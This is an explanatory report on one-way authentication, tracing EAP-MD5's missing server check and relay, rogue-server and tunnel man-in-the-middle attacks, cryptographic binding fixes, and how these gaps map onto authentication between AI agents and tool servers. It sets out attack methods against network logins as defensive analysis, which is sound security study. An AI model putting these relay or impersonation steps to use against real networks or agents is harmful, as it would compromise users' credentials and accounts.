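# One-way authentication between AI agents, and whether it repeats the EAP-MD5 flaw

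## The question and the terms it depends on

One-way authentication is an exchange in which only one of two parties proves its identity to the other. In many logins, a person types a password, but the machine that asked for it doesn't prove its own identity. EAP-MD5, a method for logging a device on to a network, is a classic case because the server doesn't prove its identity to the device. The Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) is a framework that can carry many login methods. Aboba, Blunk and colleagues (2004), in *Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP)*, list the MD5 method among them and call the device that logs in the "peer". "EAP client" is the safer name for the device, since people who build AI systems also use "peer" for an agent working with another.

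AI agents now also log in to other programs, and sometimes to each other. An agent might pay through a payment service or accept a job from another company's agent. If only one side proves its identity, does the exchange repeat the EAP-MD5 flaw? The answer depends on a few terms that people often use loosely.

### Authentication, and what it is not

Authentication means checking a claim about who or what something is. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) splits the process into two steps. A party first states its claim, for instance by giving a user name, and then presents evidence for it. (Shirey's definitions are unusually careful, but they are one engineer's recommendations and have no official standing.) The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication more narrowly, as showing that a party possesses and controls something tied to an account,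 such as a password or a cryptographic key. This is closer to what computers can do, because a remote program can only show that it holds a secret, and its identity follows only if nobody else holds the same one.

Sending a secret shows that you know it, but also reveals it to the receiver. A challenge-response exchange avoids this. The checking side sends a challenge, often a fresh random number, and the other side returns a value that it could only have computed from both the challenge and the secret. Shirey describes a version for logging in to a mail server. The server sends a unique time stamp *t*, and the client replies with its name and MD5(*t* ‖ *K*), where *K* is a secret that both sides hold and ‖ means that one string follows the other. MD5 is a hash function. It turns any input into a short value of fixed length, and nobody should be able to recover the input from that value.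 The server computes the same value from its own copy of *K* and compares the two. *K* never crosses the network, and a recorded reply won't work for a later login because the time stamp will have changed. However, the client receives only a time stamp, which anybody could have sent, so it has no proof of the server's identity.

In Shirey's usage, a credential is a data object that supports a claim of identity or permission and that its holder can present repeatedly, like a police badge. The main example on the internet is the public-key certificate, in which an organisation called a certification authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The key's owner signs with a matching private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so presenting one does not prove that the presenter is its owner. The owner must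 also sign something fresh with the private key, which is another challenge-response exchange but does not use a shared secret.

Authorization is a separate decision about what a party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes authentication as supplying the "who". The service still has to decide whether this agent may take this action, for this person, at this time. Either can occur without the other. Aboba and colleagues note that policy may bar an EAP client from the network even after it authenticates successfully. A cinema ticket, by contrast, authorizes its holder to enter without identifying them.

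Encryption hides the content of messages from outsiders, but two programs can set it up correctly without any evidence of who is at the other end.

### Three ways to abuse a missing check

Impersonation means posing as one party when dealing with another. The impersonated party need not take part, or even be online. For example, a fake bank website that collects passwords impersonates the bank, which may only find out weeks later.

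In a relay, the attacker passes genuine messages between two genuine parties. Some car thieves do this with two radios. One thief holds a radio near the house where the key is, another holds one by the car, and the radios pass the signals back and forth unaltered. The thieves don't forge anything or break any cryptography. The car unlocks because the right key answered its challenge, though from further away than the car's designers assumed.

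A man-in-the-middle sits between two parties and reads, relays or changes their messages while each believes it is talking to the other. In Shirey's example, Alice and Bob agree on an encryption key without checking where the messages come from. The attacker blocks their direct connection, poses as each of them to the other, and agrees a separate key with each. Both halves of the conversation are then strongly encrypted, but the attacker can read all of it. The categories overlap, since a man-in-the-middle can relay messages, and the attacker in Shirey's example impersonates two people at once. Separate terms are still useful because a defence against forged messages may not stop relayed ones.

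### One direction, both directions, and what TLS proves

NIST's definition of an authentication protocol allows both one-way and mutual designs. The exchange must show that the party logging in holds a valid secret, and may "optionally" show that this party is talking to the intended verifier. One-way authentication of the EAP-MD5 kind omits the second proof. In this report, mutual authentication means a single, linked exchange in which each party proves its identity to the other. This is a little stricter than NIST's wording, under which a protected session is mutually authenticated once both participants have authenticated. The difference matters when the two proofs come from different mechanisms.

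Most traffic on the web, and most traffic between agents and remote services, runs over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. TLS encrypts, and it also authenticates, but ordinarily in one direction only. Under the current standard, IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the server always authenticates and the client does so optionally. (The IETF is the body that publishes internet standards.)

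The server proves that it controls its domain name. When a client connects to, say, pay.example, the server sends a certificate for that name and signs part of the exchange with its private key. The client checks that the certificate leads back to a certification authority it already trusts, that the certificate is still valid, and that the name matches the address it meant to reach. Because the client relies on the authority, it doesn't need to have connected to this server before. The client then has good evidence that it is connected to whoever controls pay.example, but no evidence that this person is honest or that pay.example is the company the user had in mind. A fraudster who registers a similar name can obtain a valid certificate for it.

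The caller has not yet proved its identity. In practice, services use the encrypted connection to ask for a password or, very often, a bearer token, which is a credential that works for whoever holds it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes this as the typical arrangement, in which the client is anonymous to TLS and relies on tokens that an attacker can steal and replay.

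The alternative is mutual TLS, or mTLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. Budzyn and colleagues want it for all traffic between agents. Their reason is that neither agent is a mere customer of the other, so the calling agent should confirm that it has reached the right one, and the receiving agent should confirm who is calling before it processes any content. This is a design argument and not an experimental result, but it follows fairly directly from what the two kinds of TLS prove. (mTLS does not make either agent honest. It establishes names.)

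Ordinary TLS is therefore also one-way, but it authenticates only the server, whereas EAP-MD5 authenticates only the client. So an agent protocol that runs over TLS starts from a different position than EAP-MD5, and the objection that "only one side authenticates" is too vague unless it specifies which side.

### Agents, tools and a booking

South defines an AI agent as identified and authorized software that uses a language model to interact with external resources. An agent can query a database, send an email or spend money, unlike a chatbot that only produces text. It chooses its actions while it runs, based on instructions that may be vague or may arrive inside a document or an image. An ordinary program would instead wait for somebody to press a button.

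A tool server is a program that offers functions or data to an agent. A planner is an agent that divides a job into tasks and hands them to other agents. An agent's peer agents are the other agents, including planners, with which it exchanges tasks or results.

Two open standards, each with its own login rules, cover most of this ground. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A "host" is the AI application, a "client" is the connector inside it, and a "server" provides the tools (Model Context Protocol, specification overview). The main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets agents find each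 other and delegate work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that states its name, address, skills and login requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed" and can end in a result. The agent that sends the task sees none of the other's tools, memory or internal plan. Ghumare describes MCP as the protocol for using a tool and A2A as the protocol for delegating to another agent, and expects a typical A2A agent to call MCP servers to do its work.

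In an invented example that involves all of these parts, an employee asks for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for under 400 euros. The employer's planner turns this into a booking task and sends it over A2A to a booking agent run by a travel company. The booking agent finds a seat and calls a payment tool over MCP to charge the employer's account. The payment tool confirms the charge, and the booking agent returns a ticket number to the planner.

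There are two channels here, and the booking agent sits on both. It receives requests on the first and makes them on the second, which fits South's remark that agents can act as both clients and servers. Since each channel has two directions, there are four separate things to prove:

| Channel | Who needs the proof | Proof of whom | What an impostor could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and booking agent | Planner | Booking agent | Collect the traveller's details and return a ticket number for a seat that does not exist |
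| Planner and booking agent | Booking agent | Planner | Order flights at the employer's expense |
| Booking agent and payment tool | Booking agent | Payment tool | Collect payment details and confirm a charge that never took place |
| Booking agent and payment tool | Payment tool | Booking agent | Charge the account directly |

### A gap inside a channel and a gap between channels

The common worry that agents repeat the mistake of EAP-MD5, because they verify their tools but not their peers, combines two separate gaps. This report bases the distinction between them on the specifications.

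The gap in EAP-MD5 is within one channel, between the EAP client and the server. The client proves its identity but never verifies the server's. The equivalent in the booking case would be a booking agent that proves its identity to the payment tool but does not check that the server answering it is the payment tool. An impostor could take the tool's place, and the booking agent could not detect it.

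An agent that verifies its tools but not its peers can carry out an impostor's request over a secure channel. Suppose the booking agent and the payment tool use mTLS correctly, but the booking agent accepts tasks from any caller. A stranger could then pose as the planner and order a flight. The employer would pay for the ticket even though the booking agent and the payment tool had correctly identified each other, because the booking agent never checked who sent the order.

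The two gaps need different repairs. A designer can close the gap inside a channel by adding authentication in the missing direction. But no addition to the exchange between the booking agent and the payment tool will establish who sent the task unless it carries proof of where the task came from. South makes the related point that a service may have to identify the agent, the user it is acting for, or both.

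A single system can have both gaps, and one can look like the other. If the booking agent proves its domain name to the planner through ordinary TLS but the planner proves nothing in return, the channel between them is one-way, whatever happens on the payment side. Knowing that an agent "does not verify its peers" is therefore not enough. Each channel needs to be tested separately in both directions, and another test is needed to see whether anything one channel establishes about the caller reaches the next.

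## How EAP-MD5 works and what its missing check allows

EAP-MD5 dates from the era of dial-up internet access, when a customer's modem rang the provider's number and the provider checked which customer was calling before connecting them to the internet. The customer had less reason to check who had answered, since the modem had dialled the number itself. NIST's *Recommendation for EAP Methods Used in Wireless Network Access Authentication*, by Hoeper and Chen (2009), traces the missing check to this setting. Fewer attacks seemed relevant on a point-to-point telephone line, so the early EAP methods offered neither mutual authentication nor keys to protect later traffic. Leaving these out was never entirely safe, and Aboba and colleagues point to documented attacks on the telephone system. It became much less safe when engineers reused EAP for shared office networks and then for wireless ones,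 where anyone within radio range can send messages to a laptop.

### The three parties

EAP defines only four types of message (request, response, success and failure) and the rules for their order, but leaves their content to a method such as MD5-Challenge. EAP can run before the client has an IP address, which is necessary because the client has not yet been let onto the network.

Take an invented office in which an employee opens a laptop. The laptop is the EAP client. It connects by radio to an access point on the hallway ceiling, which the standards call the "authenticator". The name is a little misleading, because the access point usually authenticates nobody. It forwards messages to a back-end server in a locked room. The server holds the passwords, checks the laptop's answer and tells the access point whether to open the network. The access point only has to read the outer fields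 of each message, so a company can adopt a new login method without replacing its access points. (A small network can put both roles in one device. The exchange is then the same with one party fewer.)

Under the 2004 standard, every EAP client and EAP server must support MD5-Challenge. An access point that only forwards messages is exempt if it can work with a server that supports the method. Networks don't have to use MD5-Challenge, and a client that does not accept the server's chosen method can refuse it and name the methods it would accept.

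However, EAP does not protect that refusal from tampering, and Aboba and colleagues warn that an attacker may steer the two sides towards a weaker method. They recommend that a network allow only one method for each user name. A weak method that every client supports is therefore a risk even on a network with a better one, if the client's settings allow both.

### The exchange, message by message

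A typical EAP-MD5 login takes five messages:

1. The access point asks the laptop for a user name. It can skip this step if it already knows the name, for instance from the socket that the laptop is plugged into.
2. The laptop sends the name, unencrypted.
3. The server sends a request through the access point. The request contains a one-byte identifier and a challenge.
4. The laptop computes a response from the identifier, the challenge and its secret, and sends it back.
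5. The server repeats the computation with its own copy of the secret. If the two values match, it sends Success and the access point opens the network. Otherwise it sends Failure.

The network side starts this exchange, whereas in many other login protocols the client does. The standard also requires the client to reply to every valid request. A request is valid if it has the correct format and arrives in the correct order, so a stranger's request can be valid too.

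The computation in step 4 comes from CHAP, an earlier login method for dial-up lines. Simpson (1996), in *PPP Challenge Handshake Authentication Protocol (CHAP)*, gives it as

*r* = MD5(*i* ‖ *s* ‖ *c*)

where *i* is the identifier, *s* the secret, *c* the challenge and *r* the response, which is always 16 bytes long.

The identifier mainly helps the server match replies to requests when the link loses or repeats a message. The server changes it with each new request, and the laptop copies it into the reply. It has only 256 possible values, so an attacker can easily guess it.

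The only evidence of identity is knowledge of the secret, which is usually a password. Simpson's standard allows a secret of a single byte, though it recommends one at least as hard to guess as a well-chosen password, and preferably 16 bytes long. Both ends must store the secret in readable form because both use it in the computation. A thief who copies the server's list of secrets can therefore log in as anyone on it.

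Simpson asks that each challenge be unique, so that an old response is useless. He also asks that it be unpredictable, because an attacker who could predict tomorrow's challenge could send it to the laptop today and use the response to log in tomorrow. Simpson is assuming here that the laptop will answer a challenge from an attacker.

If the values match, someone who knows *s* computed *r* after the server issued *c*. This is good evidence that the real client is switched on and reachable. It's weaker evidence that the client is at the other end of this particular connection, because the same *r* would be correct whoever delivered it. The formula includes nothing about the connection, such as the name of the server, access point or network, or a random number chosen by the client.

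The laptop, like the client in Shirey's mail login, gets no proof of the server's identity. The final Success message carries no evidence that the sender knows the password, because its four bytes hold only a code, an identifier and a length.

### The method's own list of claims

None of this was a secret. Aboba and colleagues require the specification of every EAP method to state which protections the method claims, and their own entry for MD5-Challenge is a column of noes. The main ones are:

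| Property | Claimed for EAP-MD5? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual authentication | No | The client gets no proof of the server's identity |
| Integrity protection | No | The client cannot detect forged or altered messages |
| Replay protection | No | An attacker can send the client old messages again |
| Confidentiality | No | The user name and the rest of the exchange cross the link unencrypted |
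| Key derivation | No | The login leaves no shared key to protect later traffic |
| Resistance to dictionary attacks | No | An eavesdropper can test password guesses offline |

EAP's definition of replay protection covers every message in the method, including the final Success or Failure. This is why the entry for replay seems to conflict with Simpson, who credits the changing challenge with stopping replays. A fresh challenge protects the server against an old response, but it does not protect the laptop against an old challenge or an old Success.

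### The rogue server

An attacker can pose as the server without the password or any cryptographic skill. They can set up their own access point near the office and run a program behind it in place of the server. The program asks for a name, sends an arbitrary challenge, ignores the response and sends Success. The laptop cannot distinguish this from a genuine login, because it receives the same kinds of messages in both cases and cannot check the Success message in either. Aboba and colleagues name EAP-MD5 as their example of a method that exposes the client to such a "rogue authenticator".

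The EAP standard requires a client to ignore a Success message that arrives immediately on connection, before any method has run. The rule is meant to stop an impostor from skipping mutual authentication by sending Success early. It gives an EAP-MD5 client little protection, because an impostor can complete the whole method without knowing any secret.

The laptop then sends its traffic through the attacker's equipment. The attacker can read or change whatever the laptop has not encrypted separately. TLS still protects the connections that use it, so NIST advises people on untrusted wireless networks to rely on TLS or a virtual private network. NIST also describes rogue networks that pose as a traveller's home network to collect roaming fees.

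The rogue server alone does not get the attacker into the real office network, because the real server has not taken part and so has not admitted anybody.

### The live relay

An attacker can get in by relaying the real server's challenge to the employee's laptop. The attacker connects to the office's real access point and gives the employee's user name, and the server replies with a challenge. The attacker cannot compute the response, so their false access point presents the same identifier and challenge to the laptop as its own. The laptop computes the correct response, the attacker passes it to the real server, and the server sends Success to the attacker's connection.

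The attacker neither learns the password nor breaks MD5. The challenge is unique and unpredictable, as Simpson asks, but this does not stop the attack because the laptop answers within the time allowed. EAP's time limits may also be long, since some logins have to wait for a person to type. Simpson acknowledges that protocols like CHAP are "incapable of protecting against realtime active wiretapping attacks".

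After the login, the attacker can disconnect the laptop and use the network as the employee, or stay in the middle and read the laptop's traffic while relaying it to the real network. The second option is harder to notice because the employee's connection works normally. It also defeats CHAP's precaution of repeating the challenge at random intervals during the connection, because the attacker can relay each new challenge to the laptop. An attacker who has disconnected the laptop will fail the next challenge.

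By relaying messages, the attacker impersonates the network to the laptop and the laptop to the server. So EAP-MD5 is unreliable even in the one direction it authenticates, at least when an attacker can get between the two parties.

Such attacks were practical. *An Initial Security Analysis of the IEEE 802.1X Standard* (2002) examined the standard that carries EAP messages over office networks, used together with the wireless standard of the time. It reports operational tests of a man-in-the-middle attack and of session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a connection after the login, and concludes that the combination would never be secure enough without significant changes. The paper studied the wider design rather than EAP-MD5 in particular, so its tests don't show how often attackers used a relay to break into real EAP-MD5 networks.

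### Harms with other causes

It would be easy to blame the missing direction for everything that is wrong with EAP-MD5. Two of its best-known weaknesses have separate causes.

EAP-MD5 allows offline password guessing. Someone who records a single genuine login has *i*, *c* and *r*, so they can put guessed passwords through the formula until the result equals *r*, without contacting the server again. A machine that computed ten billion hashes a second would try all of the about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in 21 seconds. *How to Break EAP-MD5* (Liu and Xie, 2012) describes an efficient attack that first finds the password's length and then searches offline among passwords of that length.

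Replacing the password with 16 random bytes makes guessing infeasible, because there are 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. But the rogue server and the live relay still work, since neither depends on finding the secret. Replacing MD5 with a stronger hash function would not stop them either.

EAP-MD5's lack of server authentication makes the password easier to guess, although an eavesdropper can also guess it without impersonating anyone. An attacker who can pose as the server does not have to wait for a genuine login to record, and can also choose the challenge. The attacker can then prepare a table of responses to that challenge in advance and look up the laptop's answer in it. NIST lists attacks with chosen challenges among the ways of extracting a credential.

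The other weakness is that EAP-MD5 produces no session keys, which are short-lived secrets that the two ends agree on during the login and then use to protect their traffic. Once the server has sent Success, nothing in the method connects later messages with the party that logged in. Aboba and colleagues list what an attacker with access to an unprotected link can then do, including injecting and altering data and hijacking the whole session. The attacker could let the laptop log in to the real server and take over afterwards, without having to impersonate the server.

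A dial-up line partly made up for this, because the caller who had just logged in stayed at the other end until somebody hung up. A radio link doesn't ensure that later messages come from whoever logged in.

### Would server authentication alone have been enough?

Suppose a designer had repaired only the missing direction. The laptop sends a random number *n*. The server replies with its certificate, the usual challenge *c* and a signature over both *n* and *c*. The laptop checks the signature, and only then computes its MD5 response. Nothing else changes. The standards contain no such method, but what they do say about relays, keys and guessing is enough to work out how it would perform:

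| Attack | With the server's proof added | With session keys from the same login as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue server that has no contact with the real one | Stopped | Stopped |
| Live relay | Not stopped | Attacker can carry or block traffic, but not read or alter it |
| Takeover after a genuine login | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Guessing from a recorded login | Not stopped | Not stopped, unless encryption also hides the response |

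The rogue server fails because it doesn't have the private key that matches the certificate, but the relay still works because the attacker doesn't need that key. The attacker forwards *n* to the real server and returns the server's signature to the laptop. The laptop correctly concludes that the real server is live and has just issued this challenge. It answers, the attacker forwards the answer, and the server correctly concludes that the real client is live too. Each party has proved its identity to the other, but the attacker still holds the connection that the server has opened.

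So server authentication alone would have removed the easiest attack and left the more damaging one. To defeat the relay, the login must also give the two ends a fresh key that the attacker does not have and that protects everything sent afterwards. An attacker who relays such a login can then only delay or cut off the encrypted messages. NIST requires, separately from mutual authentication, that nobody except the authenticated parties be able to take over the exchange once authentication is complete. The usual way to ensure this is to tie the authentication to the creation of the keys. Such a tie is generally called cryptographic binding, meaning proof that an authentication and the channel carrying it have the same two endpoints.

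Producing keys without authenticating the server would be no better, since the laptop could agree on a key with an impostor, as Alice does in Shirey's example. Aboba and colleagues rule this out by requiring every EAP method that produces keys to authenticate both sides. Wrapping the old MD5 exchange in an encrypted tunnel that authenticates only the server is not enough either, since an attacker can open a tunnel to the server and relay the laptop's answers through it.

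The access point complicates the repair because EAP runs between the laptop and the back-end server. Even perfect mutual authentication between those two does not identify the access point to the laptop. Usually, the server gives the new key to the access point, which then shows the laptop that it has the key. This is evidence that the server trusts the device, but it does not establish the device's identity. If an attacker has compromised a genuine access point that still follows the protocol correctly, the server will still give it the key, and NIST says that nobody can detect the compromise from the exchange.

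### How the standards responded

Aboba and Simon published the remedy, a first version of EAP-TLS, in 1999. It runs the TLS handshake inside EAP messages. The 2004 standard still required everyone to support MD5-Challenge, even though it warned that the method exposed clients to rogue networks.

*Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Method Requirements for Wireless LANs* (Stanley, Walker and Aboba, 2005) lists seven properties that a login method must have to be suitable for a wireless network. Mutual authentication is one of them. Others include generating keys with an effective strength of 128 bits, resisting dictionary attacks and protecting against man-in-the-middle attacks. The document is informational and not an internet standard, but the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi approved its content.

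A less familiar requirement is that both ends must finish with the same view of what happened, including which credentials each side presented and accepted, and must be able to tell this login apart from every other one. EAP-MD5 cannot meet this requirement because the client has no server credential to accept. Stanley and colleagues name the method as non-compliant and say it satisfies none of the mandatory, recommended or optional requirements. At the time, every EAP implementation still had to include it.

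These rules applied only to wireless networks. EAP-MD5 stayed in use elsewhere until Microsoft deprecated its version when it released Windows Vista, which affected remote access, virtual private networks and logins over wired office networks. In 2009, NIST published requirements that made mutual authentication compulsory for US federal wireless networks. In 2018, it marked the document as out of date and referred readers to the IETF's standards.

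EAP-TLS became one of the main replacements. *The EAP-TLS Authentication Protocol* (Simon, Aboba and Hurst, 2008) specifies it as a method that uses certificates on both sides and produces keys. *EAP-TLS 1.3* (Preuß Mattsson and Sethi, 2022) specifies the current version. In its full exchange, each side sends a certificate and a signature within a single handshake that also creates the shared keys. An attacker in the middle can forward the handshake but cannot obtain those keys from it. Wi-Fi equipment widely supports the method, and 5G networks use it as the default for logins with certificates.

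EAP-MD5 authenticates only the client. Under the 2022 EAP-TLS standard, the server must authenticate with a certificate, but it only "should" require one from the client. An EAP-TLS network that omits the client's certificate therefore has one-way authentication of the server, as in ordinary TLS.

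## Why two separate one-way checks are not mutual authentication

The EAP standard (Aboba et al.) defines mutual authentication as two sides authenticating each other "within an interlocked exchange", and says that two independent one-way methods running in opposite directions do not count. Combining EAP-MD5, which authenticates only the client, with ordinary TLS, which authenticates only the server, therefore does not meet the definition, whether they run one after the other or one inside the other.

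Both checks can succeed without involving the same two parties. In a reflection attack, one of the parties may be absent. *Symbolic verification of cryptographic protocols using Tamarin* (Basin, 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a key. Alice sends Bob an encrypted random number. Bob proves his identity by returning the number decrypted, along with an encrypted number of his own for Alice to decrypt. An attacker who doesn't know the key can pose as Bob by opening a second conversation with Alice and sending her own encrypted number back to her. Alice decrypts it because the second conversation requires her to, and the attacker returns her answer in the first. Alice completes the exchange although Bob took no part in it.

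In other cases both parties are present, but the two checks have different endpoints. Aboba and colleagues describe a network device that completes one login method with the client, then forwards the next method to another party without the client's knowledge. EAP therefore allows only one authentication method per conversation, except inside a tunnel that protects against man-in-the-middle attacks.

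The standard allows a different protocol in each direction. The danger comes from running two separate authentications without cryptographic proof that they belong to the same session.

### A login inside a one-way tunnel

In the early 2000s, many organisations wanted to keep their existing passwords and login methods, but those methods often didn't produce session keys or authenticate the server. Several proposals, including PEAP and EAP-TTLS, ran the old login inside a TLS tunnel. The server proved its identity with a certificate when the tunnel opened, and the client then proved its own with the old login. The tunnel hid the login from eavesdroppers and produced strong keys, and organisations didn't have to issue a certificate to each user.

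Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2002), in *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols*, showed that an attacker could impersonate the client if the client also used the same login outside a tunnel. Puthenkulam, Lortz and colleagues (2003), in *The Compound Authentication Binding Problem*, set out the attack in stages. In the office from the earlier example, it would go as follows:

1. The attacker opens a tunnel to the real server. The server proves its identity, but the tunnel does not require the attacker to prove anything. The attacker and the server now share the tunnel's keys.
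2. The attacker also runs a false access point. The employee's laptop connects to it, and the access point asks for the ordinary login without a tunnel.
3. The server sends its challenge through the tunnel. The attacker passes the challenge to the laptop and passes the laptop's response back.
4. The server accepts the response and opens the network to whoever holds the tunnel's keys, which is the attacker.

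The laptop gets no useful connection and eventually stops trying. By then the attacker no longer needs the laptop, unless the server requires another login.

Every check in this attack succeeds. The server correctly concludes that the employee's laptop computed the response, and that whoever opened the tunnel holds its keys. It wrongly infers that these are the same party. The laptop wrongly infers that the access point asking for its login belongs to the office network. The server did prove its identity, but it proved it to the attacker. (A bearer token sent through ordinary TLS has a similar shape, since it too identifies the caller inside a channel that authenticates only the server.)

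A stronger login does not necessarily solve the problem. *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*, a set of slides for a Cambridge workshop by Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi (2003), uses the login method of mobile phone networks as its example. That method already authenticates both sides and produces its own keys, which can protect the later traffic from a relay if the method runs alone. Inside PEAP as designed at the time, the server did not use these keys. It protected the wireless link with the tunnel's keys, which the attacker had. The 2002 paper therefore calls tunnelling a step backwards for logins that were already strong. It traces the problem to the login itself, which runs the same way with or without a tunnel.

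### How cryptographic binding repairs the tunnel

Asokan and colleagues consider three repairs. An organisation could issue separate credentials for use inside and outside the tunnel, but this gives up much of the benefit of keeping the old ones. The tunnel could require the client to authenticate too, but a client that can do that hardly needs a second login inside. The third repair is cryptographic binding, which ties the login to the tunnel that carries it.

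In the design by Puthenkulam and colleagues, the binding comes after the login inside the tunnel has finished. Let *T* be a key from the tunnel and *K* a key from the login. Both sides should now be able to compute

*X* = PRF(*T*, *K*)

where PRF is a pseudorandom function, which mixes its inputs into a value that nobody can predict without the key. (If several logins ran inside the tunnel, the computation repeats with the key from each.) The server then picks a random number *n*<sub>S</sub> and the client picks a random number *n*<sub>C</sub>. Leaving out some fixed labels, the two sides derive three further keys:

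- The server's checking key is PRF(*X*, *n*<sub>S</sub>).
- The client's checking key is PRF(*X*, *n*<sub>C</sub>, *n*<sub>S</sub>).
- The session key is also PRF(*X*, *n*<sub>C</sub>, *n*<sub>S</sub>), but with a different label, so it has a different value.

The server sends *n*<sub>S</sub>, the login result, and a tag that it computes over the whole message with its checking key. The client recomputes the tag. If the tags match, the sender knows both *T* and *K*, and the client replies with *n*<sub>C</sub> and its own tag for the server to check. If the client's tag is wrong or never arrives, the server releases no keys to the access point.

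The attacker in the tunnel attack has *T*, because they opened the tunnel, but doesn't have *K*, while the laptop has only *K*. Only the server has both, so neither the attacker nor the laptop can compute *X* or produce a valid tag.

Mixing the two keys into the session key without exchanging tags would be a weaker fix. The attacker could not read or forge the later traffic, but the server would still record a successful login, and the laptop would detect a problem only when it failed to decrypt what it received. Puthenkulam and colleagues regard the tags as necessary and the new session key as additional protection.

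Binding does not work for EAP-MD5 because the method produces no *K*. The formula uses an empty value instead, so the attacker can compute *X* from *T* alone. *The Compound Authentication Binding Problem* (Puthenkulam, Lortz and colleagues, 2002), an earlier version of the same draft, concludes that tunnels are unlikely to provide a long-term solution for one-way methods such as EAP-MD5. Jari Arkko, who annotated a copy of that version, was more optimistic. He thought such a login is safe in a tunnel if the client always checks the server's certificate and does not use the same password for anything else. This seems right for the tunnel attack, but it depends on an organisation's settings and habits, which the protocol can't enforce.

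Even where binding is possible, the attacker may be able to avoid it. If a server supports binding but still accepts older clients that do not, the attacker can carry out a downgrade attack. Because the attacker opens the tunnel, they can pose as an older client and skip the check. The binding messages in the 2003 design include a version number, which prevents an attacker from forcing a return to an earlier version that also has binding, but it can't help with clients that have no binding messages at all. The server must therefore refuse those clients, so an organisation gets the full benefit only after it has upgraded or excluded all of them.

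Binding also worked less well in practice than its designers hoped. *An inconvenient truth about tunneled authentications* (2010) reports that most tunnelled logins remained open to man-in-the-middle attacks despite binding and other countermeasures. The affected protocols included PEAP and EAP-FAST, both widely used.

### The usual binding favours the server

The EAP standard's definition of cryptographic binding requires the client to show the server that one party acted as the client throughout, but the server's corresponding proof to the client is optional. Hartman, Wasserman and Zhang (2013), in *Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Mutual Cryptographic Binding*, found that the client can remain exposed even when both sides prove that they know the login's key.

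In their example, a company's print server and financial application both rely on the same login server to check users. An attacker who has taken over the print server uses it to intercept a user's connection to the financial application and impersonate that application. The print server offers the user's computer a tunnel, takes the login out of the tunnel, and forwards it to the login server as an ordinary login. Because the login comes from a genuine user through a genuine company service, the login server correctly approves it.

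The login server then sends the print server a key called the Master Session Key (MSK), as it would for any service a user logs in to. The usual binding uses this key as *K*. The print server already has *T* because it created the tunnel, so it can compute a valid tag and pass the user's check. The user's computer may then mistake the print server for the financial application and send it confidential data.

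Hartman and colleagues call this a server insertion attack. It mirrors the tunnel attack, with the extra tunnel on the client's side of the attacker. Against this binding, the threat comes from a legitimate service that lies about which service it is. An outsider with a false access point couldn't complete the attack because the login server would not send them the MSK.

They fix this by binding with another key from the same login, the Extended Master Session Key (EMSK). Only the client and the login server hold the EMSK, so the print server cannot compute the tag. Each side must prove that it took part in both the tunnel and the login, and knowing the MSK must not be enough to forge either proof. The client must also be able to abandon the login if it cannot confirm the server's identity.

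This remedy works only if the login inside the tunnel produces an EMSK, which EAP-MD5 does not. It also can't be used in networks that deliberately place a trusted server in the middle, because that server can't obtain the EMSK either. If the stronger binding is optional for this reason, the two sides must use a key from the login to protect the negotiation over whether to use it, and the client must be able to refuse the weaker form. The remedy also doesn't protect anything the client sent through the tunnel before the binding check.

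A client that properly checked the tunnel's certificate would stop the attack earlier, since the print server could not present a certificate for the login server. Hartman and colleagues thought clients often failed to do this. There was no standard way to name a login server in a certificate, many clients made it easy to turn the check off, and others checked who had issued the certificate but not whose name was on it. In their 2013 survey, EAP-TTLS had no binding, EAP-FAST used the MSK for binding, and TEAP, a tunnel method then still in draft, supported the stronger form.

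They also argue that mutual authentication is a property of a particular exchange, although people usually treat it as a property of a method. The same method can provide it in one exchange and not in the next, depending on whether the client checked a certificate or completed the right binding. They therefore recommend that software record whether mutual authentication took place and, if it did not, withhold by default the services that depend on it.

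### Degrees of authentication

Part of the difficulty is that "authenticated" can mean several things. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, put the main meanings in order of strength. Basin restates his definitions as guarantees to a party *a* that has completed a run of a protocol, apparently with a party *b*:

- Aliveness: *b* has previously been running the protocol.
- Weak agreement: *b* has previously been running the protocol, apparently with *a*.
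- Non-injective agreement on some data: in addition, *b* acted in the role that *a* expected, and the two agree on the data.
- Injective agreement: in addition, each run by *a* corresponds to a separate run by *b*.

All four assume that both parties are honest. A protocol can provide aliveness without weak agreement. In one of Basin's examples, Alice sends Bob her name and a random number that only Bob can decrypt. If the right number comes back, Bob must have been running the protocol, so aliveness holds. But Alice's name is unprotected, so an attacker can replace it with Charlie's. Bob then thinks he is answering Charlie, so weak agreement fails.

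Injective agreement rules out replays. If Alice signs a message containing only her name and Bob's, Bob can be sure that she once meant to talk to him, but an attacker can send him the same message repeatedly. None of the basic definitions requires the authenticated party to have been active recently, though a protocol designer can add a time limit to any of them.

EAP-MD5's place on this scale depends on the direction. The placement below follows from Simpson's formula, in which the response depends only on an identifier, a secret and a challenge. The placement also assumes that nobody can guess the secret and that only the client uses it to answer challenges.

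| Guarantee | To the server, about the EAP client | To the EAP client, about the server |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Yes, and recent, because the challenge is fresh | No |
| Weak agreement | Only if the client uses the secret for this server alone | No |
| Non-injective agreement | On the identifier and challenge, under the same restriction | No |
| Injective agreement | As above, because each challenge is unique | No |

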